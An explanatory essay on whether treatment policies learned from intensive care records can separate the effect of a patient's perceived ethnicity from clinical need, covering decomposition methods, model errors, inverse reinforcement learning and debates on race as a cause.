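# Can a learned treatment policy show that ethnicity, and not clinical need, changed a patient's treatment?

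## Learned treatment policies and the question asked of them

A learned treatment policy is a model, fitted to data, that maps a patient's condition to a treatment or to a probability for each available treatment. Researchers fit such models to hospital records to describe how doctors practise, to infer what doctors are aiming for, or to recommend treatment. The records usually include race or ethnicity, so researchers can easily compare the treatments a policy selects for different groups, and these often differ. Clinicians may have treated patients differently because of their ethnicity, but the groups may also have differed in how ill they were or in something doctors noticed and didn't record.

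Some people who build learned treatment policies hope to use them to distinguish the influence of ethnicity from that of clinical need. Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, list "detecting bias" as a benefit of readable models of medical decisions. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, ask whether a change in sepsis treatment is due to the patient's ethnicity or to clinical features. Whether a learned policy can answer that depends on what was recorded, what kind of policy it is, and what "due to" means.

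### What an intensive care record holds

Intensive care units (ICUs) are a popular source of data because staff measure patients around the clock and record most of what they give them. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) released *MIMIC-IV*, which contains the records of 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2022. The tables include laboratory results, charted observations, fluids, drugs and procedures, and the date of death if the patient died within a year of leaving hospital.

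To fit a policy, researchers cut each stay into short steps, often an hour long. Each step has a state (the patient's measurements at that point, sometimes with their history) and an action (the treatment the staff gave), and each stay ends with an outcome such as survival. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) set up the treatment of low blood pressure this way. Their state was 14 clinical variables plus the time, and they used four actions: nothing, a quick infusion of fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), or fluid and vasopressor together. They warn that even this full state may leave out things the clinicians knew, such as what they saw when examining the patient.

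Ethnicity in MIMIC comes from the hospital's admission system. Staff record it anew at each admission, and the MIMIC documentation warns that it may change from stay to stay. MIMIC-IV also has only one field for both race and ethnicity. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes race as a socio-political construct that divides people by perceived physical differences, and ethnicity as a matter of shared culture, including language, religion, diet and nationality. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) found 33 different entries in the field and reduced them to five groups by keeping the first word of each and pooling the rare ones.

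Recorded ethnicity is the value in that field. Self-identified ethnicity is what the patient would answer if asked, and perceived ethnicity is what the clinician takes the patient's ethnicity to be when deciding on treatment. The three can differ. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked 4,333 parents in Michigan for their child's race and compared the answers with the record. Exact matches ranged from 41% to 78% across three health systems, and still only from 79% to 88% after the categories were collapsed to five or six. Observers' accuracy varies by group. In one US health survey that Lu and colleagues cite, observers agreed with 96% of people who identified as Black but with only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

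A claim that ethnicity changed a doctor's decision is a claim about perceived ethnicity, because doctors can react only to the ethnicity they believe a patient has. The record has no column for perceived ethnicity. The recorded ethnicity may sometimes come close to it by accident. Freed and colleagues note that staff who feel uncomfortable asking may enter their own best assessment, but this is the guess of whoever registered the patient, who is probably not the person choosing the drug.

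### Three kinds of learned policy

The simplest learned treatment policy is a behaviour clone, a model fitted to predict the treatment clinicians gave from the patient's recorded state. In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) write such a policy as π(a | z, h), the probability of action a given the latest observations z and the patient's history h. For any patient, the probabilities of all the actions add up to one. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probability to what clinicians did. Clones can predict treatment quite well. Deuschel and colleagues predicted antibiotic prescribing in intensive care with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.57 for a plain logistic regression.

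A clone combines the habits of everyone whose decisions are in the data, unless its makers tune it to one person. *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning* (Knecht, Zink and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for individual clinicians. Either way, the clone describes what clinicians tended to do with patients whose records looked alike, but not why they did it.

Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to explain clinicians' decisions by inferring the goals, called rewards, that would make those decisions sensible. But a decision can be sensible because of a fact the researcher doesn't have. Benac and colleagues imagine doctors who always give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, a conventional method might conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors act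 badly, even though all of them chose correctly. On the real ICU data, with every recorded feature included, the conventional method matched the clinicians' action only 63% of the time. Missing information and disagreement among doctors may each explain some of the mismatches.

A recommending policy starts instead from a goal that its designers choose. Reinforcement learning uses only past patients' data to find the treatment rule that would earn the most reward, since experimenting on new patients would be unsafe. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) stresses that a policy's behaviour depends heavily on the reward. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) reports that rewarding pain relief alone led to actions associated with higher mortality, while rewarding both pain relief and survival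 led to policies associated with lower mortality.

The OVISS study, which the clinicians' guide *ABC’S of AI* summarises, trained a model to recommend when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. It projected that the odds of death would have been about a fifth lower if clinicians had followed the model's recommendations. The patients came from 232 US hospitals, according to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, and their baseline characteristics included race and ethnicity.

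A large language model also acts as a recommending policy when someone describes a patient's case and asks what to do. Its "state" is the text of that description, and its output is a recommended treatment, even if its makers did not fit it to any hospital's decisions.

If a clone treats two ethnic groups differently, that is at least some evidence about how past clinicians practised. A difference in a recommending policy is much weaker evidence, because it may result from the goal the designers set, and the policy may advise things that no clinician in the data would have done.

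### Ethnicity, severity and treatment

Perceived ethnicity has a direct effect on a treatment decision, such as whether to give a particular patient a vasopressor, if the same clinician would choose differently on perceiving the patient as Black rather than White, with the clinical facts held the same. Statisticians call the two possible choices potential outcomes, although "outcome" here means the treatment, not whether the patient survives. Only one of the choices ever happens. The other is a counterfactual, which no dataset contains, however large.

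A causal diagram of ethnicity, severity and treatment helps to keep track of other possible explanations. An arrow runs from severity to treatment, because sicker patients get more treatment. An arrow straight from ethnicity to treatment represents the direct effect, which is in dispute. The remaining question is how to connect ethnicity with severity.

Suppose one group happens to be older because of when its families moved to the city, and older patients arrive in worse shock. Age is then a confounder, a variable that affects treatment (here through severity) and differs between the groups without being caused by ethnicity. In the diagram, an arrow runs from age to severity, and a plain line joins age to ethnicity. Suppose instead that patients from one group arrive sicker because they fear discrimination and put off coming to hospital, which Licoppe and colleagues mention as a possibility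 for Hispanic patients. An arrow then runs from ethnicity to severity, and severity is a mediator, a variable that ethnicity affects and that in turn affects treatment, though the recorded data could look the same in both cases.

Differences in severity can make a raw gap (a difference in treatment rates with nothing adjusted for) badly misleading. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B arrive severely ill, and doctors give a vasopressor to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, regardless of ethnicity. Group A gets the drug 56% of the time and group B 44%, a raw gap of 12 points even though ethnicity has no direct effect on treatment. If doctors instead give the drug to only 60% of severe cases in group A and nothing else changes, group A's rate falls to 44%. The raw gap disappears, but severely ill patients in group A are now less likely to get the drug than equally ill patients in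 group B.

Comparing patients at the same recorded severity gives the adjusted gap, which would be zero in the first version and would show the undertreatment in the second. But this comparison can adjust only for what the record contains.

### Three claims that people run together

The study by Licoppe and colleagues is useful because three claims that are easy to confuse all come up in it. The first, that treatment rates differ between ethnic groups, is about averages. The second, that the model's output changes when its ethnicity input changes, is about a piece of software. The third, that ethnicity changed what clinicians did, is about why people acted as they did.

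The researchers took 376,211 emergency department visits from the Boston hospital and trained a neural network to predict whether the patient was admitted, using age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint and a few other details known on arrival. The raw admission rates were 43.4% for White patients, 28.6% for Black patients and 25.0% for Hispanic patients. They then trained a second model with race as an extra input. Compared with the first model, its average predicted chance of admission was 1.9 percentage points higher for White patients, 3.1 points lower for Black patients and 5.0 points lower for Hispanic patients. Both models had an overall accuracy of 76.8%.

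The researchers tested whether the second model was using the race entry. When they resampled the data so that every group was equally large, shifts of 3.2 points up for White patients, 1.5 down for Black patients and 3.0 down for Hispanic patients remained. When they shuffled the race labels before feeding them in, the average shift for each of these groups shrank to 0.3 points or less, so the model's output did depend on the label. They are much more careful about drawing conclusions about the hospital, and write that the associations "should not be interpreted as causal".

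That caution is right because only the claim about the model can be tested directly. Anyone with access to a model that takes ethnicity as an input can change that one entry, hold everything else fixed and compare the outputs (a swap test). But nobody can send the same patient back through the same emergency department on the same night with a different perceived ethnicity. The record also lacks much that could explain the pattern, including income, housing and full insurance details. Licoppe and colleagues don't know who decided on each admission, since patients can insist on a bed or refuse one. A clone reproduces the effects of all these factors without separating them from the effects of prejudice.

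The claim about the model can be true when the claim about the clinicians is false, and vice versa. In the earlier example, the doctors treat by blood pressure alone. If low pressure occurs in 35% of one ethnic group and 15% of another, a clone that receives ethnicity but not blood pressure will learn to give Treatment A with probability 0.35 in the first group and 0.15 in the second. Changing the ethnicity entry then moves its output by 20 percentage points, though no doctor considered ethnicity. Conversely, a clone trained on the decisions of doctors who do discriminate, but without ethnicity among its inputs, has no ethnicity entry to change. It passes the test trivially, so the result is no evidence about the doctors.

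Mistaking one claim for another leads to wrongly finding bias or wrongly ruling it out. In a study of 15,601 ICU stays in MIMIC-IV by patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), *Potential source of bias in AI models* reports that non-White patients received a median of 2,060 ml of fluid on their first day, against 1,690 ml for White patients. This gap alone doesn't show that one group was overtreated or the other neglected, because the non-White patients also had slightly higher lactate, a blood marker that tends to rise in severe sepsis, and the data don't include fluid given before the ICU. A hospital that retrained its ICU staff because of the raw gap might be correcting a fault they don't have, while leaving the real cause, if there is one, unaddressed elsewhere.

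Freed and colleagues warn that studies relying on incorrect ethnicity records may miss real disparities or find ones that don't exist. Findings of no difference need equally careful interpretation. *The impact of ethnic background on ICU care and outcome in sepsis* found that intensive care treatment was similar in all ethnic groups among more than 17,000 US patients with sepsis. That is reassuring if the groups were equally ill on arrival, but if one was sicker, similar treatment rates could be hiding undertreatment, as in the invented example where the raw gap was zero.

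## Comparing policies learned from different ethnic groups

Comparing the treatment rates of two groups of patients reveals little about the clinicians if the groups were not equally ill. In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) found that ventilator use differed by ethnicity, but warned that confounders might explain the differences. Researchers can make a closer comparison with a learned policy by fitting it to the treatment of White patients, running it on the records of Black patients, and checking its predictions against the treatment the Black patients received.

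Jeong and colleagues set out this method for sepsis in November 2024. The project began with two abstracts for a 2022 workshop. *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes inferring clinicians' goals and looking for differences by gender and ethnicity. *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment by Learning the Expert Policy* describes using behaviour cloning to learn a policy from some patients and applying it to others.

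### Training on one group and applying the policy to another

The method has four steps:

1. Choose one group, say White patients, and collect their measurements and treatments hour by hour.
2. Train a model to predict the treatments from the measurements. This gives an estimate of how clinicians treat White patients in each recorded condition.
3. Run the model on the records of another group, say Black patients. The output estimates how clinicians would have treated them if they had followed the policy they use for White patients.
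4. Measure the distance between that output and the treatment the Black patients actually got.

Jeong and colleagues call the output of step 3 a counterfactual policy. This is a strong name, because the calculation changes which patients the model learned from but not what any clinician perceived.

The researchers prepared two datasets. The first contains 9,306 encounters from MIMIC-IV with adults who had sepsis. They included only patients in the medical ICU because sepsis after surgery may have different causes. Each record covers 72 hours around the presumed onset. The second dataset covers 54,594 patients from Mass General Brigham, a network of 12 hospitals in New England, starting from their arrival in the emergency department. For each hour, the researchers sorted the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which makes 25 possible actions.

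The paper's only results for a learned policy come from behaviour cloning. A small neural network predicted which of the 25 actions clinicians took with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. The paper doesn't say which dataset this figure comes from or how well the network did for each ethnic group. It lists several ways to measure the distance between two groups' policies but leaves the measuring to future work. It also plots average doses over time by race. The patterns differ, but the plots don't adjust for how ill the patients were. The results therefore can't answer the paper's closing question of whether ethnicity or clinical features cause a change in treatment.

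It is also unclear whether the model's inputs included ethnicity. The paper lists 42 features, 40 related to sepsis plus gender and ethnicity, and does not state that ethnicity was left out. Including it could distort the comparison. Suppose a researcher codes White as 1 and Black as 0, then trains the model on White patients only. Because the entry is always 1, training cannot separate its contribution from the model's general tendency to treat, and some of that tendency may end up in the weight on ethnicity. When the researcher runs the model on Black patients, the entry becomes 0 and that part of the tendency is lost. The predictions then change for a reason unrelated to how anyone treated Black patients. Leaving ethnicity out of the inputs avoids this problem.

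A second oddity in the design is that the network, as Jeong and colleagues describe it, takes in a patient's whole window of measurements at once and outputs a treatment for every hour in it. Its prediction for three o'clock could therefore depend on the blood pressure at four o'clock, which the clinician did not have when choosing the drug and which the drug may have raised.

### The decomposition underneath

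With simple enough data, the method needs no machine learning. Take an invented example in which clinicians give a vasopressor to 80% of severe cases and 30% of mild cases in group W, and to 70% and 30% in group B. In group W 60% of patients are severe, and in group B 40%. Applying each group's policy to each group's patients gives four treatment rates:

| | Under W's policy | Under B's policy |
|---|---|---|
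| Group W's patients | 60% | 54% |
| Group B's patients | 50% | 46% |

The actual treatment rates are 60% for W and 46% for B, a raw gap of 14 points. Applying W's policy to B's patients gives a rate of 50%. This is 10 points below W's actual rate, and since only the patients differ, those 10 points come from the mix of severity. The other 4 points come from clinicians treating the two groups differently at the same recorded severity, because B's patients are treated at a rate of 50% under W's policy but 46% under their own.

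In general, write p(s) for the share of a group's patients in state s, and π(s) for the probability that clinicians treat a patient in that state. Then, summing over all states,

raw gap = Σ [p_W(s) − p_B(s)] π_W(s) + Σ p_B(s) [π_W(s) − π_B(s)].

The first sum is the part due to mix and the second is the part due to policy. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a calculation of this kind in 1955, and research on health disparities such as *Measuring Changes in Disparity Gaps* (2022) still cites it. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each did something similar with regressions. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) explains the method for a racial gap in wages. It fits one regression per race, then splits the gap into a part that differences in the explanatory variables account for and a part that they don't. According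 to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), the explained part closely matches Kitagawa's if the regressions have a separate term for every cell that her method would use. A behaviour clone replaces the regression and can handle many more variables, but the arithmetic is the same.

The 4 points are an adjusted gap, but they don't establish an effect of ethnicity, because clinicians could have been reacting to something unrecorded, such as a heart condition that makes vasopressors risky. Interpreting the gap as an effect requires two assumptions, and training a better model establishes neither. The first, subset ignorability, is that among patients who reached the decision, perceived ethnicity is independent of the decisions they would have received, given the recorded features. The second, overlap, is that both groups occur at every combination of features compared.

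Even as a description, the 4-point figure depends on which group's patients are used to calculate it. Applying B's policy to W's patients gives 54%, which attributes 6 points to policy and 8 to patient mix. The policy effect is larger here because the policies differ only for severe cases, and W has more of those.

The choice of policy can reverse the conclusion. If clinicians in the example treated 40% of B's mild cases instead of 30%, group B's treatment rate would rise to 52%. W's policy would treat 50% of B's patients, so clinicians would seem to favour B by 2 points. But B's policy would treat 58% of W's patients, compared with the 60% actually treated, so clinicians would also seem to favour W by 2 points. Both calculations are correct, but a single average hides that clinicians treat severe patients less often in B than in W, and mild patients more often.

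Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found that such reversals are common in real data. They divided the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care into two parts, and repeated this for 139 subsets of patients. With linear regression, at least one part changed sign in 27 subsets when the reference group was switched. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model, this happened in 76 subsets, and in 19 of those the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's condition on admission appeared to add 2.1 points to their death rate when women were the reference, but to subtract 0.7 points when men were, though the second figure was not distinguishable from zero. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts always to report the results with each group as the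 reference. This advice is especially relevant to learned treatment policies, which are usually flexible models of the kind that reversed most often.

Reporting the gap separately for different kinds of patient also helps. In children's emergency care, *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) reports wider demographic differences where clinicians had more discretion, such as when a child's vital signs were normal. Averaging over all children would make these differences look smaller.

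### What a distance adds, and what later studies compare

Jeong and colleagues considered measuring the distance between policies, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as one candidate. It is zero when two policies give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. In the original example, the divergence of B's actual policy from W's is 0.011. If clinicians had treated 90% of B's severe cases instead of 70%, it would be 0.015. The divergence is positive in both cases, so it doesn't show which group gets more treatment.

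Measuring how far a policy is from individual treatment decisions also requires a baseline. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* compares a policy's doses with the clinicians' doses at every time step, so the measurement is practical, although the paper uses it to compare reward designs, not ethnic groups. But some disagreement is inevitable. If clinicians treat 80% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, a policy that always picks the more common choice for each severity will disagree with them in 20% of severe and 30% of mild cases. That is 24% of all cases in group W and 26% in group B, which has a larger share of mild cases, even if clinicians follow the same policy for both groups. Researchers would have to subtract this disagreement before attributing the rest to a difference in policy.

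Most work since 2025 has addressed related questions. The closest paper is probably *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025), which fits a model of admission decisions separately to each racial group in MIMIC and infers the risk of death at which clinicians admit a patient. Clinicians admitted 7.4% of White patients to intensive care and 4.3% of Black patients. Yet the inferred threshold was higher for White patients (a risk of 4.7%, against 3.9%), which would mean that White patients had to be sicker to be admitted. Asian patients had the highest threshold, at 6.4%. These thresholds are only as accurate as the model's estimates of risk in each group, but they show that a group admitted more often can also have a higher threshold for admission.

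Other recent studies share part of the method. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) trains on White patients and tests on the other groups, but it predicts patients' outcomes rather than clinicians' decisions. Struja, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating equitable care in the ICU*, studied 19,419 admissions for sepsis and found no difference between White patients and other groups in how much ventilation, dialysis or vasopressors reduced deaths. Clinicians could still give these treatments unequally even if they work equally well. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) separates differences in ventilation between Black and White patients by the causal path that produces them.

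### Gaps that the model hides or invents

The arithmetic so far assumes that the learned policy accurately describes what clinicians do. It may not, and its errors may differ between the two groups.

The 2026 study that trained on White patients had 3,560 of them, but only 383 Black, 143 Hispanic and 119 Asian patients to test on. Training on White patients and applying the policy to Black patients at least uses the large group for training, where the data is most needed. Quintero and colleagues would also want the reverse, but that means learning a policy with 25 actions from a few hundred people. A single model for all groups is trained mostly on White patients, so its overall AUROC can look good while its predictions for Black patients are poor.

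A model that fits badly can make a difference in illness look like a difference in policy. Suppose clinicians follow the same policy in both groups, treating 80% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones. A clone that learns from group W but fails to pick up severity might predict a 60% treatment rate for both groups, when clinicians treat 50% of group B. The 10-point gap looks like undertreatment, but it arises entirely because a smaller share of group B's cases are severe.

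Regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps a model's weights small so that it doesn't learn noise, can hide a real difference between groups or produce a false one. If one model covers both groups and has a term for ethnicity, the penalty pulls that term towards zero. A true difference of 10 points among severe cases might shrink to 5 or disappear, and when the group is small, accuracy hardly falls. If researchers fit a separate model to each group, the penalty can instead create or widen a gap, because it usually has more influence where there are fewer data. Suppose that, in the original example, it moves B's two treatment rates halfway towards B's average of 46% and leaves W's alone. Severe cases in B then appear to get the drug 58% of the time instead of 70%, and mild cases 38% instead of 30%. The gap among severe cases grows from 10 points to 22, and B's mild patients seem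 to be overtreated when they aren't.

How a model represents a patient's history also affects how well it predicts treatment. Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, predicted the treatment of 20,932 patients with sepsis, again with 25 actions. Logistic regression scored 0.82 with current measurements alone, 0.88 with the previous treatment alone, 0.91 with both, and 0.92 with summaries of earlier history added. Jeong and colleagues list no past treatments among their features, and their score of 0.83 is close to the score from current measurements alone, though the patients and models differ.

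The errors also depended on how stable the patient was. Matsson and colleagues found that a model with only the previous treatment scored about 7% below their best readable model for fairly stable patients, but 9% to 11% below it for patients whose condition was changing fast. If one ethnic group tends to arrive less stable, a crude summary of history will fit that group worse, and the extra error can be mistaken for a difference in care.

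Adding past treatment only partly solves the problem, because it can hide a real gap. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, point out that patients often stay on the same treatment from one decision to the next, so the previous treatment tends to dominate the model. If clinicians are 10 percentage points less likely to start a vasopressor in group B in the first hour, and afterwards just continue whatever they chose, group B's treatment rate is 10 points lower in every hour. But a model given the previous treatment predicts all the later hours correctly for both groups, so the average gap between the learned policies over a 20-hour stay is only half a point. Matsson, Litman and Johansson fit one model for whether clinicians change the treatment and another for what they change it to. They do this for accuracy and readability,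 but the same split would help here because it separates decisions to start a drug from the far more frequent decisions to continue as before.

Two checks would catch many of these problems. Researchers can compare predicted and actual treatment rates at each level of severity, within each group, using patients the model wasn't trained on. They can also split the White patients at random, train on one half and run the whole comparison on the other. Any gap between the halves is an error of the method, and gives some idea of how large a gap between ethnic groups must be before it is worth explaining.

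### Why inferred goals don't settle the matter

Inverse reinforcement learning seems to offer a way around these difficulties because it tries to infer clinicians' goals from their actions. If researchers could show that clinicians put less weight on the survival of Black patients, that would nearly settle whether ethnicity, and not clinical need, changed treatment.

Decisions alone don't determine the goal behind them, for three reasons listed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A reward that is the same whatever happens makes every decision optimal, including the ones clinicians made. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which decisions are optimal. Even setting these cases aside, the same behaviour may be the best choice under two quite different goals. Researchers often add assumptions until only one reward fits,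 as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes, but then the answer comes partly from the assumptions. This ambiguity matters a great deal to someone asking about motives, but it need not matter to someone who only wants a good policy, because any reward with the same optimal policies will do, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

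Doctors' beliefs make it even harder to tell why treatment differs between groups, because different beliefs and values can lead to the same decisions. Suppose a doctor gives a drug whenever the chance that it saves the patient, times the value of saving them, exceeds the harm from side effects. For a patient in group W, the doctor puts the chance at 20%, the value at 100 and the harm at 10, so the patient gets the drug (20 − 10 = 10). A similar patient in group B doesn't get it. The doctor might value that patient's life at only 25 (5 − 10 = −5), think the drug has only a 5% chance of working in group B (5 − 10 = −5), or expect a harm of 25 from side effects (20 − 25 = −5). The first explanation is prejudice in the plainest sense. In the other two, the doctor may hold a false stereotype or may know something true about the patient that the record lacks.

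Benac and colleagues describe existing versions of inverse reinforcement learning that allow for mistaken beliefs, imperfect planning and changing goals. These versions are more realistic, but each adds another possible explanation for the same decisions. Missing information is also a possible explanation, and when Benac and colleagues allowed for it, the share of ICU decisions their model matched rose from 63% to 89%.

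Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, compared ethnic groups using inferred rewards. They inferred a reward from the treatment of MIMIC-IV patients, discarded the half of the stays in which clinicians departed furthest from it, and inferred a new reward from the rest. Then they calculated how much each group would gain if clinicians followed this consensus. The results section reports that Black patients with low blood pressure would gain more than White patients, with no such difference in sepsis. The introduction reports these findings the other way round. Bovenzi and colleagues take the difference as a sign of disparities in the quality of care.

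The evidence for this racial difference is thin. The difference was 0.0098, on a scale where the reward for a state can range from −1 to 1. There were sixteen tests, covering four patient characteristics in two diseases on two measures, so about one should fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. The test for race gave a p-value of 3.6%. The consensus also comes mostly from White patients, who made up 3,843 of the 4,488 people with low blood pressure, while 349 were Black. If Black patients differed in some way that the recorded state missed, suitable treatment for them could look like a departure from good practice.

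Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many rewards fit any policy. They reply that discarding the outlying stays changed the recommended treatments, so their two rewards can't be equivalent. The rewards do differ, but that doesn't show that either is what the clinicians were aiming for.

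## What it means for ethnicity to cause a treatment decision

If a comparison of learned policies had none of these faults and still found a gap between two ethnic groups, whether ethnicity caused the gap would depend on what it means for ethnicity to cause anything. Some statisticians say ethnicity can't be a cause. Others think it can, but they disagree about what else researchers should let vary with ethnicity, and that choice can determine whether the effect is large or negligible.

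### The objection that nobody can change a person's ethnicity

The statistician Paul Holland used the slogan "no causation without manipulation" in a 1986 article. A causal effect compares two potential outcomes for the same person, so a cause has to be something that person could have had or gone without, like a drug in a trial. Nobody can assign a patient a different ethnicity, and on this view changing it would produce a different person. In *Causation and Race* (2003), Holland concludes that race is not a causal variable, although it still matters to causal research because an intervention may work differently in different racial groups.

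*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) describes a related problem of timing. If race affects people from birth, it partly shapes their schooling, income and health. Researchers who control for these factors remove some of the effect they want to measure. If they don't control for them, they can't separate the effect of race on a particular decision from its earlier effects.

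Some researchers reject the requirement that a cause be something people can manipulate, as Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021) note in *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*. The economist James Heckman, whom Kohler-Hausmann quotes, replied that Holland confuses the practical problem of measuring an effect with the theoretical problem of defining it. That is a good reply where the obstacle is practical, as with smoking, whose effects researchers estimate without ordering anyone to smoke. Ethnicity is a harder case, because a smoker could easily have been the same person without smoking, but it is much less clear who a given patient would be if born into another ethnic group. *Causal agnosticism about race* defends the more cautious position that it is reasonable to withhold judgment on whether race is a cause.

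### Perceived ethnicity as the cause

*Measuring Racial Discrimination* (National Research Council, 2004) notes that researchers cannot randomly assign race, so they need a way to connect what their experiments do manipulate with claims about discrimination. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), Greiner and Rubin do this by defining the treatment as the ethnicity that the decision-maker perceives, which makes the decision-maker the one who receives it. A doctor cannot change a patient's ethnicity but could have perceived it differently, for example if the chart had shown a different name.

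Greiner suggests in *Timing Is Everything* that the treatment, in the causal sense, begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Researchers can hold fixed whatever was settled before then, such as the patient's age or a blood test from the ambulance. They can't safely hold fixed what came later, such as the doctor's note on how much pain the patient seemed to be in, because perceiving the patient's ethnicity may have influenced it.

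Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, use the same idea to separate two decision-makers. A police officer decides whether to arrest someone, and a prosecutor who reads the officer's report decides whether to bring charges. Y(b) is the prosecutor's decision if they perceive the person as Black, and Y(w) is their decision if they perceive the same person as White. The effect of perceived race on charging is the average of Y(b) − Y(w) among arrested people. The officers may have discriminated, but they made the arrests and wrote the reports before the prosecutor perceived anyone's race.

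Hospitals have similar stages, as when a triage nurse sends patients on to a doctor. Intensive care fits the model less well, because the same team may treat a patient for days. After the first few hours, the recorded blood pressure partly reflects treatment that the team chose after perceiving the patient's ethnicity.

Treating the decision-maker's perception of ethnicity as the cause leaves out everything that happened to the patient before the encounter. In a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". Their approach also assumes that it doesn't matter how the decision-maker forms the perception. A surname and a strong accent may both lead a doctor to perceive a patient as Hispanic, but the accent also suggests that the patient might need an interpreter.

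### Whether ethnicity can vary on its own

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) proposes studying the elements of race one at a time. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015) quotes a list of them that includes skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. An experimenter can't reassign a patient's race but can change the name, address or dialect in a case description. The results may also be more useful, because a hospital that learned its doctors were responding to language and not to surnames would know to hire interpreters.

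In *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, Pepinsky (2014) endorsed the idea before Sen and Wasow's article appeared, but suspected that such studies manipulate the conditions in which people encounter race rather than race itself. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the bundle metaphor makes the elements look independent. If a racial category gets its meaning from how its parts fit together, changing one part may change what the others mean.

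Kohler-Hausmann's main argument is that discrimination can't be defined as the effect of race with everything else the same. She draws on the constructivist view that racial categories are products of history, including slavery, segregation and immigration law. On this view, the categories consist of social positions and meanings, and skin colour and ancestry are only the signs by which people recognise them. An experiment that holds everything except race equal therefore also holds equal much of what makes up race.

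She gives the example of a researcher who puts the same high-school diploma on the CVs of a Black and a White applicant. Segregation left large differences in school quality, so an employer may read the same diploma differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, imagine a prosecutor who reads that police arrested two people, one Black and one White, in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor expects a Black person to be there but not a White person, so the two cases still don't look equivalent despite the shared location. They argue that choosing what to make equal is a moral decision about which similarities entitle people to the same treatment.

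This argument is convincing against anyone who claims to have isolated the effect of race itself, but experiments can still be useful. Kohler-Hausmann calls audit studies, which send decision-makers matched applicants of different races, important and valuable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that researchers can test for discrimination empirically if they defend their assumptions. If a doctor refers only one of two patients with identical charts, that decision still needs explaining. The doctor may have read the charts differently, and then someone has to judge whether that was acceptable.

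### A family of race effects

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, accepts that race may consist partly of the features that go with it, but denies that a causal effect must hold those features equal. For one decision-maker facing one case, he writes an effect of race as

y(1, v) − y(0, v′).

Here y is the decision, 1 and 0 stand for the two racial groups, and v and v′ are the other features of the two people, such as their neighbourhoods. The contrast is causal because both terms concern the same decision-maker in the same situation, although v and v′ may differ.

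If they do match, the result is an all-else-equal effect. To average it, researchers choose one set of weights, ρ(v), for both groups. Writing ȳ for the average decision across decision-makers,

all-else-equal effect = Σ ρ(v) [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)].

The within-race effect gives each group its own weights, q₁ and q₀, so that the people compared have the features typical of their group:

within-race effect = Σ q₁(v) ȳ(1, v) − Σ q₀(v) ȳ(0, v).

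To estimate a mixed effect, researchers hold some features equal across groups and let the rest follow each group's own distribution. In a study of police violence, for example, they might hold equal whether a civilian openly carries a weapon, which may justify force, but let dress and neighbourhood differ between groups.

The within-race effect splits into the same two parts as the raw gap in Kitagawa's calculation, a policy part and a mix part. The policy part becomes an all-else-equal effect with group 0's weights. The mix part comes entirely from the features associated with race, and can be large even when decision-makers ignore race.

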